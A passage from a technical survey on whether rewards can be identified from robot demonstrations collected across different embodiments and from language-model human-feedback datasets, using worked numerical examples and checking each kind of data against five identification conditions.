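5. Correct behavioural model: doubtful. Zhan and colleagues describe a study of an American roundabout that used cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. It predicted drivers' decisions about as well as a neural network did, with much less training data. In the Google Maps study, the best model assumed that drivers compare many routes over the next ten steps and only the best route after that. It matched 50.3 per cent of routes, against 50.1 per cent for the standard soft-optimal model. The difference is too small to show how people really plan, and two models that predict almost equally well can still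 lead to different rewards.

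## Robot demonstrations across different bodies

Cars respond to their pedals in much the same way everywhere, so driving data can leave a driver's preference for speed undetermined, no matter how many cities the data come from. Robots differ far more in how they respond to commands. The same command may swing one arm across a table in half a second and another in three seconds, and a third arm may not reach that far. Roboticists have pooled large collections of demonstrations from robots with many different physical forms, or embodiments. Most come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. If operators want the same thing whichever robot they steer, these collections contain the variation that driving data lack.

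### What the collections contain

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories to make *Open X-Embodiment*, the best-known collection. It has more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, and each trajectory records one attempt at a task. The researchers count 527 skills, mostly ways of picking something up and putting it down.

*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that four types of robot supply over 85 per cent of the real trajectories, and that many of the others appear in only one or two of the 60 datasets. If there are a million real trajectories in total, the other 18 types average at most about 8,000 each.

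Several other large collections vary the rooms and tasks but use only one type of robot. The figures in this table come from the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), except those for Open X-Embodiment.

| Collection | Robot types | Trajectories | Tasks | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 22 | Over 1 million | 527 skills | 34 laboratories |
| DROID | 1 | 92,000 | 86 | 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World | 1 (over 100 copies) | Over 1 million | 217 | 106 scenes |
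| Galaxea Open-World | 1 | 100,000 | 150 categories | 50 scenes |

*RDT2* (2026) gives DROID's size as 76,000 trajectories rather than 92,000. Either way, DROID's 564 scenes all show the same arm, so they vary what the operator sees much more than how the arm responds.

RoboMIND is much smaller than Open X-Embodiment but better suited to comparing robots. According to *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026), it has 107,000 trajectories from four embodiments, all collected under one protocol. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) covers 20 medical robots and 33 task families, in settings from simulation to live clinical procedures. The robot data in *Being-H0.5* (2026) span 30 embodiments and about 14,000 hours, but much of this material comes from Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot World and RoboMIND.

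Researchers also add recordings of people using their own hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) combines up to 45,938 hours of human data with 14,618 hours of robot data. A human hand and a robot gripper doing the same task would be a strong contrast for identifying a reward, but researchers often collect human data to fill gaps in the robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, people tidied a spice rack in a kitchen where the robot had no recordings. Adding the human data nearly doubled the robot's scores on the target tasks. An observer comparing the two bodies would want recordings of both in the same kitchen.

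### A speed limit or a taste for slowness

Suppose an operator uses an arm to carry a full cup to a shelf. The trip takes four seconds at low speed and two at high speed. The operator loses w for every second and a further s if the arm moves at high speed, perhaps because they worry about spills. With a noise level of 1 and no discounting over so short a trip, the log-odds of choosing high speed are

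2w − s.

A hasty operator (w = 1, s = 0) chooses high speed on 88 per cent of trips, and a careful one (w = 1, s = 4) on 12 per cent.

Now suppose both operators use an arm whose software limits its speed, and every trip takes four seconds whatever they ask for. Their recorded trips look the same, so an observer who knows about the limit learns nothing about s from them. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will mistake it for caution. After seeing 200 slow trips and no fast ones, and taking w to be 1, this observer would be confident that s was above 6, even if every operator was hasty.

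A few trips with the unlimited arm would show whether operators avoid high speed when they can choose it. But these trips determine only 2w − s, so an operator with w = 3 and s = 8 would also choose high speed 12 per cent of the time. Although the two arms differ greatly, together they give only one equation for the two unknowns, because the limited arm's speed never varies.

A second unlimited arm with a different trade-off would give another equation in w and s. Suppose this arm takes six seconds at low speed and two at high speed, so the log-odds of choosing high speed are 4w − s. The careful operator now chooses high speed half the time, while the operator with w = 3 and s = 8 chooses it 98 per cent of the time. Records from the two unlimited arms therefore determine both w and s.

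This works only if the operators of both arms have the same reward. Ji and colleagues point out that most datasets in Open X-Embodiment use one robot in one fixed environment, so when the robot changes, the laboratory and operators usually change too. Suppose the second laboratory tells its careful operators to work quickly, which raises their w to 2. They choose high speed 98 per cent of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that w is 3 and s is 8 in both laboratories, when neither laboratory has that pair of values.

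Ji and colleagues address the shortage of data from rarer robots by replaying recorded paths in simulation with nine different robots and inserting the new robot into the video. Training on the resulting 4.4 million trajectories raised success rates by 24 to 45 per cent on combinations of robot and gripper that the policies had not seen. But the new trajectories don't help identify rewards, because nobody made any choices with the new arms. They could even mislead researchers if the speed-limited arm's slow trips were replayed on an arm without that limit, because the operator would appear to have chosen to move slowly.

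### What different bodies share

The equations for several environments require the same states and actions, or at least the same reward features, but different robots have different states and actions. O'Neill and colleagues converted every robot's actions into seven numbers that describe the position, orientation and opening of its gripper, or how fast these change. They did not align the coordinate systems and let each dataset keep its own control scheme, so a number may stand for a position on one robot and a velocity on another. They warn that the same seven numbers can produce very different motions. A reward based on these numbers would therefore favor different motions on different robots.

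Features of the objects are easier to share across bodies. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. The number of pens in the cup means the same thing in both cases. If the reward is a weighted sum of such features, demonstrations from both bodies can help determine the weights.

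But a reward based only on objects leaves out anything the operator cares about in the movement itself, including the effort of steering the robot. If operators avoid tilting cups because the controller makes it awkward to turn the robot's wrist, an observer who considers only the objects may conclude that they like cups to stay upright.

The controls also shape the path. If a joystick moves the gripper along one axis at a time, the recorded paths will have right-angled corners whatever the operator would have preferred. The transition law must therefore describe the robot together with its controls, including any delay and the operator's camera view. An observer can't learn all of this from the arm's model name.

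Hand-held grippers avoid some of these problems because people move them directly. *RDT2* uses about 10,000 hours of recordings made with these grippers in more than 100 homes, then runs the trained policy on two different robot arms fitted with the same gripper. If the same people also did the same tasks by remotely controlling a robot arm, an observer could compare how they move the gripper with and without the arm's limits.

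### Instructions and missing failures

Operators usually do what someone has asked them to. Every episode in Open X-Embodiment comes with an instruction such as "place the mug in the sink" (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). The operator may not care where the mug goes, so the goal that the data can reveal is mostly the assigned task, which the observer can already read in the instruction.

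The instruction leaves open how gently to put the mug down or how close to pass to a glass, and an operator's own values may show in these choices. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a similar setting, in which they added a known task reward to a person's lasting preferences. If the same operator handles glasses gently across many different tasks, gentleness is probably not part of any one task. The laboratory could still require it, so an observer would also need to know what operators were told in training.

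Another problem is that most recorded demonstrations succeed. Lee and colleagues describe Open X-Embodiment as heavily skewed towards success, and they gave all its original episodes the highest score. Leaving out failures distorts estimates of both the policy and the transition law. Suppose an operator uses quick and slow grasps equally often, and quick grasps fail 40 per cent of the time while slow grasps fail 5 per cent of the time. If the laboratory deletes the failures, quick grasps make up only 39 per cent of the remaining recordings, and they always appear to work. An observer who trusts these recordings can explain the operator's apparent preference for slow grasps only as a dislike of quick movement.

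Newer collections include failures, but many of these don't come from people. RoboArena, which Lee and colleagues added to their data, contains attempts by robots running trained policies. A model can learn from such failures what failure looks like, but not what a human operator would do in the states that follow.

### Learning a reward from several bodies

Zakka and colleagues introduced a method that learns a reward from videos of different bodies doing the same task, without a record of their actions. They first train a neural network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding:

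1. Take a frame from one video and find the most similar moment in another, which may show a different body.
2. From that moment, search for the most similar frame in the first video.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the distance in time between this frame and the starting one.

Frames from the same stage of the task end up with similar embeddings. The reward for a state is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ,

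where φ(s) is the state's embedding, g is the average embedding of the videos' final frames and κ sets the scale. In other words, the reward rises as the scene comes to look more like a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations by three different bodies and used it to train a fourth, in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The four bodies were a short stick, a medium stick, a long stick and a gripper, with about 1,000 successful demonstrations each. The gripper took more than twice as long as the long stick, which could sweep up all the blocks at once. The reward worked better on the unseen body than the other learned rewards they tried. They also used videos of real people to train a simulated robot arm, but did not train a real robot.

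In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) repeated the sweeping test with unsuccessful attempts included, which they made by adding random actions to trained policies. With Zakka and colleagues' method, the new body then didn't get a single block near the zone. A likely reason is that the method treats the last frame of every video as the same stage of the task, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

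Learning from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts helped, and so did learning from 600 attempts sorted into groups by quality, but neither method did as well as the original method with only successful demonstrations. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the feedback didn't include the disagreements and mistakes that real people would introduce.

The newest models learn from much larger collections and are meant to score any robot on any task. Lee and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which take in images and text, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a robot in a video followed an instruction. To make up for the lack of failed attempts in the data, they paired some successful videos with the wrong instructions and cut others short. Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

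Lee and colleagues' larger model had an average error of 0.67 points on a test set covering 14 embodiments, but 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. They kept the tasks in the training and test sets separate, but not the robots, so the average mostly measures performance on new tasks. They then used the model's scores as the reward to train a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer, and from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel. When a person supplied the reward, the success rates were 90 and 75 per cent.

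*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million trajectories from 21 embodiments, including failures and videos of people. Its model predicts how far a task has progressed and which of two attempts was better. In six new scenes at three institutions, the model separated successful from poorer attempts 32 per cent better than earlier models. Robots trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

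### Why measuring progress doesn't identify a reward

These results are good evidence that a learned reward can measure progress on a new task, and the *XIRL* results are evidence that it can do so on a new body. None of them is evidence that anyone has identified what the demonstrators wanted. The formula in *XIRL* doesn't contain a policy, a transition law or a discount factor, so the identification theorems don't apply to it. Many different rewards peak when the blocks are in the zone, and any of them might train the new body well.

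In some of Zakka and colleagues' tests, the new body learned faster with the learned reward than with the true one. The true reward gives no credit until a block reaches the zone, while the learned one gives credit along the way. So a robot's learning speed doesn't show how close the learned reward is to the true one. Mattson and colleagues found that accuracy at ranking attempts also didn't match how well a method trained the new body. The original method, trained on mixed attempts, ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the method that sorted attempts into groups, but the second method trained the new body far better.

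The way researchers label progress can also hide a preference. Liang and colleagues label frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames as t/T complete, so a slow trip to the shelf and a fast one are both half complete at their midpoints. They also show the model eight frames from each attempt, however long it lasted, so that it won't mistake length for quality. That is sensible for judging success, but it removes most of the evidence that would distinguish the careful operator from the hasty one. Time is also a poor guide to progress. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a robot may make no progress while it searches for something and then a great deal in a moment. They also caution that a better policy doesn't show that the reward measures progress faithfully.

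In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a progress model on 35 million samples and added its scores to the task's reward through potential shaping, so that the scores would speed up learning without changing the best policy. The learned term is the part of a reward that behaviour in one environment can't identify, so even a perfect version wouldn't show which behaviour an operator prefers.

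To test whether demonstrations identify rewards, researchers would record the same operators doing the same tasks with two robot arms, infer the weights of shared features, and predict how often those operators choose each speed on a third arm. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) finds that matching demonstrations of the same task across robots consistently improves policies, which supports part of this design for a different reason. It describes current collections as unpaired. A laboratory with several arms could use Villin and colleagues' method to decide which arm to record next.

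### How robot data meet the five conditions

1. Shared reward: plausible for the assigned task, since operators at different laboratories often receive similar instructions. It is unproven for the way they carry out the task, because a new robot usually means new operators and perhaps different training.

2. Shared states and actions, or shared features: not met by the recorded actions. Features such as object positions could meet it, but an observer would usually have to estimate them from video and would miss the operator's effort.

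3. Known and sufficiently different environments or discount factors: more promising than in driving. Robots respond to commands in very different ways, and Ji and colleagues' simulations show that researchers can already model how many arms move. How objects slip or tip is harder to model, and the delays and limits in the controls may be unrecorded. Large differences between robots can still be the wrong ones, as the limited arm shows. The papers on Open X-Embodiment, XIRL and RoboReward don't test the rank condition or measure operators' patience.

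4. Adequate coverage: poor. Successful demonstrations dominate, and many of the added failures come from robots. Much of the data is also repetitive. Lee and colleagues used at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment because many datasets repeat one task in one scene.

5. Correct behavioural model: untested. The soft-optimal rule treats every choice as a noisy attempt to get the most reward, but an operator may make the same slip repeatedly because the camera hides the gripper. Some recordings also continue after the task is finished, as Liang and colleagues found, and an observer who didn't trim them would infer that operators enjoy keeping the robot still.

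## Language-model feedback data

Developers of language models collect people's judgments of text, infer a reward from them, and train a model to earn more of it, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These data have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to robot collections, where the environment varies but the operators usually change along with it. Thousands of people have judged text in the same format, and the effect of adding a word is known exactly, but that effect is the same for every writer.

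The data take two forms. In a written demonstration, a person answers a prompt and the model learns to imitate the answer. In a comparison, a person reads two or more answers, usually written by models, and picks the best. Only the written answer is a demonstration in the sense used so far, since a person comparing answers makes one choice among finished texts.

### Text as a decision process

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes writing an answer as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. A special token ends the answer. The transitions are therefore deterministic and the same for every writer. RLHF typically doesn't discount, so γ is 1. *Baselines and Score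 Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets up the problem the same way.

Without discounting, potential shaping almost disappears from the total reward of an answer. Let s₀ be the prompt and s_T the finished answer, with a potential of zero. The shaping terms along the answer add up to

[Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s₀).

Every potential cancels except the prompt's, so all answers to one prompt gain the same amount and their order stays the same.

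People's written answers and their choices between finished answers don't determine the reward of each token. Suppose "Take the train" is worth 3 to someone and "Take the bus" is worth 1. The reward could come entirely from the last word, with 3 for "train" and 1 for "bus". It could also be 3 for "Take", 0 for "train" and −2 for "bus". The person would write and choose the same answers either way. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses this freedom to add a shaping reward, which gives a model credit before the end of its answer.

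An unknown constant in the reward for each prompt is harmless if an assistant only has to answer the current prompt, but it can cause harm if the assistant influences which prompt comes next. Suppose an inferred reward is 5 too high for every answer to a question about health and correct for everything else. It still ranks the answers to each question correctly, but an assistant that adds up its rewards over a conversation gains an extra 5 each time it steers the conversation to health.

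Adding writers can't remove these constants, because every writer faces the same environment. Writers who discount the future at different rates could help in principle, but the feedback datasets discussed here don't measure how writers discount from one word to the next. Such discounting makes no difference to someone who reads a finished answer.

### What a comparison reveals

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, the soft-optimal rule for choosing between two options. With a noise level of 1, the log-odds of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ are R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂), where R is an answer's total reward and x is the prompt. If people pick the first answer 73 per cent of the time, its reward is higher by 1. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction.

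*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward in one fixed environment, given unlimited samples. Soft-optimal demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, whatever the potential. Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories rule out all shaping except with potentials that are equal at every starting state, and comparisons between fragments of any length rule out shaping altogether.

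Those proofs assume that rewards are discounted and that people compare trajectories with different starting states. For text, that would mean comparing answers to different prompts, such as one about tax and one about gardening. Learning the reward of each token would also require annotators to compare fragments, down to a single token against no text. Annotators normally compare complete answers to the same prompt, so their choices, like written demonstrations, leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt.

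In practice, comparisons require less data than demonstrations. Learning a reward from demonstrations requires knowing how likely a person was to write each answer, which can't be estimated by counting repeated answers because two people almost never write the same paragraph. With comparisons, 100 people choosing between the same two answers are enough to estimate the difference in reward to within about 0.4, if they all share a reward. People can also judge answers they couldn't have written.

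*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it gives the closest approximation to the observed preferences that the model allows. It also finds that learning depends on how well the comparisons connect the answers. If nobody compares answers to one prompt with answers to another, only the reward model's assumptions connect the two prompts.

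Known features provide such a connection. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and warmth, varied prompts and answers can identify the weights. Any feature of the prompt alone cancels out when two answers to it are compared, just as the weather did for drivers. For example, a person's choice between two answers about tax doesn't reveal whether they find tax boring.

### Who judged what

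For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset of comparisons made by people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues compare the dataset with PRISM and Anthropic's older HH dataset.

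| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Median per person | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH doesn't show who made each choice. PRISM does, but its participants chose what to talk about, and Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common among people of particular backgrounds. If religious participants ask about religion and others ask about work, a difference in their ratings could come from the questions or from the people. Later turns add to the problem because the answers come from whichever model the person rated highest at the start.

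The public website Chatbot Arena is larger but has less data on each person. Visitors write their own prompts and vote between responses from two anonymous models. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

To separate differences between people from differences between prompts, an observer needs different people to judge the same text. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was built for this, with many ratings of each conversation and a record of the raters' demographic groups. In one part, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations. The dataset's ratings cover only safety, but Community Alignment extends the design to general preferences. Its shared prompts make it the best of these datasets for testing whether people have the same reward.

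Zhang and colleagues also found that language models' answers varied less than people's preferences. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and people in every country disagreed widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15 per cent of a model's sets of four answers contained at least one that favoured traditional values.

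Similar answers make a person's reward harder to identify, just as similar environments do. With 67 comparisons from one person and a feature whose true weight is near zero, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.24 if the two answers in each comparison differ by 1 in that feature, and about 2.4 if they differ by only 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues address this by asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. They then used PRISM's prompts to fine-tune models towards particular values. Models tuned on ordinary answers beat the originals little more often than chance, while those tuned on the diverse answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An AI judge made all the choices, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not how consistently real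 people would express it.

Choosing the answers this way resembles Amin and Singh's choice of environments. It makes the options more informative but doesn't change the transition law.

### Averaging people who disagree

Most reward models give each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what that score means when people's choices depend on information missing from the model's input. They call this information hidden context, and it may be the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

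Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users get a reward of 1 from general advice and 0 from advice about the grant, while the other 20 per cent get 0 from general advice and 10 from advice about the grant. The average reward is then 2 for the grant advice and 0.8 for the general advice. But if people always choose the advice they like better, 80 per cent of comparisons favour the general advice, so its fitted score is higher.

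If the grant were worth only 2 to the low-income students, the general advice would have the higher average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average rewards from such comparisons, however many there are.

They also prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can depend on answers that nobody likes best. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators put a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last. The other 40 per cent put the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last.

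| Answer | Beats brief | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief answer beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, but the detailed one gets the highest score. Without the rambling answer, the brief one would score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this as a known failure of Borda count. It matters for identification because the scores depend on which answers are compared, as well as on the annotators' preferences, so a new set of candidate answers can reverse the ranking while everyone's preferences stay the same.

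Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on HH, a real dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers by how helpful they were and the other half by how harmless. They gave the models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on both halves.

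Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25.1 per cent to 13.4, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The text explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores when they combined the two halves, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for the halves alone. This is good evidence that hidden context leaves a detectable pattern in the data. But the researchers already knew what the hidden context was. In an unlabelled dataset, the same pattern wouldn't show whether people had different values or different instructions.

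*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single model serves a mixed population best if it maximises the average reward across user types. The paper proves that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of estimators can't consistently measure how much the annotators' rewards vary. A little information helps, and full feedback from every user type is enough to learn the best policy.

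### Why two options can hide two types

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study when an observer can recover the mix of preferences in a population. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. If each person makes only one choice between two answers, the observer can't recover the mix, even with data from infinitely many people. For example, if half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair of answers splits the population evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference.

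A third option can reveal the difference. Suppose half the users give formality a weight of 3 and the other half −3, and everyone chooses among a formal, a neutral and a casual answer with formality scores of 1, 0 and −1.

| Population | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed types | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem showing that three options are generally enough if the features vary sufficiently and people's tastes are independent of the prompts and answers they see. In Community Alignment, people choose among four answers and some of the prompts are assigned, so the dataset comes close to meeting these conditions. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, which violates the independence condition. Researchers who split a four-way choice into anonymous pairs discard the information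 the theorem uses.

Three-way choices had a modest advantage over two-way choices in an experiment with simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a group of models without labels showing who had which personality. For each of the two opposites, the best model in the group predicted 58 per cent of choices when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 per cent when trained on two-way choices. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse (63 per cent, compared with 65). Models trained with the personality labels reached 71 to 77 per cent. A theorem about unlimited data therefore doesn't guarantee much improvement at the sample sizes people use.

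Several choices by the same person can also reveal types, even when each choice has only two options, as with drivers seen at two yellow lights. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied comparisons identify one person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and modern reward models have a great many. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses PRISM to personalise models, notes that few datasets are suitable for this kind of work.

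A 50–50 split can have a third cause, which is that people have no preference but the form makes them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't separate lasting disagreement, random wavering and forced answers. They propose two remedies. If the same people answer the same question twice, then

D_different − D_same = τ/2,

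where D_different is how often two people disagree, D_same is how often one person disagrees with themselves, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people. With two equal camps that never waver, D_different is 1/2, D_same is 0 and τ is 1. Letting people abstain then shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, but both changes would be cheap to make in a real study. Repeating a question also assumes that people don't just remember their first answer.

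### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers also apply IRL to the models themselves. A popular training method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts a language model until its own probabilities explain people's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is a form of IRL. The trained model contains an implicit reward for every token,

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

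where π_ref is the model before this stage of training, V is the value function and β plays the part of the noise level λ. The right-hand side is the reward plus a shaping term. So the method can recover the total reward of an answer up to the prompt's constant, but the score of a single token mixes its own reward with what it makes likely later. Apart from the comparison with π_ref, the left-hand side is what Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator.

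Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is soft-optimal for some reward on tokens, so a perfect fit is again no evidence of what its trainers wanted. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried a more demanding test in *Insights from the Inverse*. They applied IRL to models trained to avoid toxic text and reported that the recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy.

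A language model is an unusually convenient demonstrator because an observer can read its exact probabilities and start it from any text, which solves the problem of coverage. But accuracy on pairs of texts only tests whether a reward ranks answers correctly, and many rewards do this equally well. The reward also describes a trained model, and only indirectly the people whose judgments trained it.

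### Conversations and agents

*Q-SFT* (2024) models conversation so that the next state includes both the model's words and the partner's reply. The next state is therefore uncertain, and the transition law differs between partners, which is the kind of variation that single answers lack. *ArCHer* (2024) treats each whole message as one action and includes a discount factor, but this factor is part of the training problem and doesn't measure anyone's patience.

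The user is also a decision-maker in a conversation, and the assistant is the user's environment. When a company replaces its model, the same user's prompts have different consequences. Suppose a user who gets a bad answer can ask again or give up. Asking again takes effort c and brings a good answer, worth b, with probability q. With a noise level of 1, the log-odds of asking again are qb − c. If q is 0.5 and the user asks again half the time, the observer learns only that b is twice c. If a new model raises q to 0.75 and the user now asks again 73 per cent of the time, the two equations give b = 4 and c = 2. As with the unreliable door, this method works only if users notice the change.

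The existing datasets don't fit this design well. Kirk and colleagues required PRISM's participants to continue for at least one more turn and asked them to vary the length of their conversations between 2 and 10 turns, so the number of turns partly reflects instructions. Community Alignment's conversations last two to four turns. A company's own logs would be better because they could include the same users before and after an update, and those users wouldn't have been told to keep going.

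In a conversation, a user's choice between two answers can also depend on how they expect the conversation to continue. A user may prefer an answer that ends with a question because they expect a useful follow-up. If the next model handles follow-ups badly, the same user may prefer a different answer. An observer who assigns the reward to the answer alone will think the user's values have changed, as happened with drivers and short gaps at a merge.

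Agents, models that use tools such as web browsers and file systems, add further variety. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic as long as the tool adds no randomness. Real websites change and real programs fail, so agent logs do contain different environments. But the model takes most of the actions in them, so the evidence about people comes from what they approve, interrupt or undo. For example, a person who lets an agent delete files only when there is a backup shows how much they dislike losing them. To use such choices, an observer would need to know what the person saw and how likely they thought a mistake was.

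### How feedback data meet the five conditions

1. Shared reward: not met for questions about values. Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide disagreement within each of five countries. Datasets that identify their annotators at least allow an observer to estimate separate rewards, which HH does not.

2. Shared states and actions, or shared reward features: met better than in driving or robotics, since everyone reads and writes the same kind of text. Different languages use different tokens, so a multilingual observer would need features such as tone or accuracy.

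3. Known and sufficiently different environments or discount factors: known but not different for single answers. Conversations and agent logs have different environments, but an observer would have to estimate how users, assistants and tools respond.

4. Adequate coverage: good for the kinds of answer that models often write and poor for the rest. Written demonstrations cover far too few of the possible answers to show how likely a person was to write each one.

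5. Correct behavioural model: doubtful. A forced choice records a preference even when the person has none. Pooling people with different rewards generally breaks the Bradley–Terry model too.
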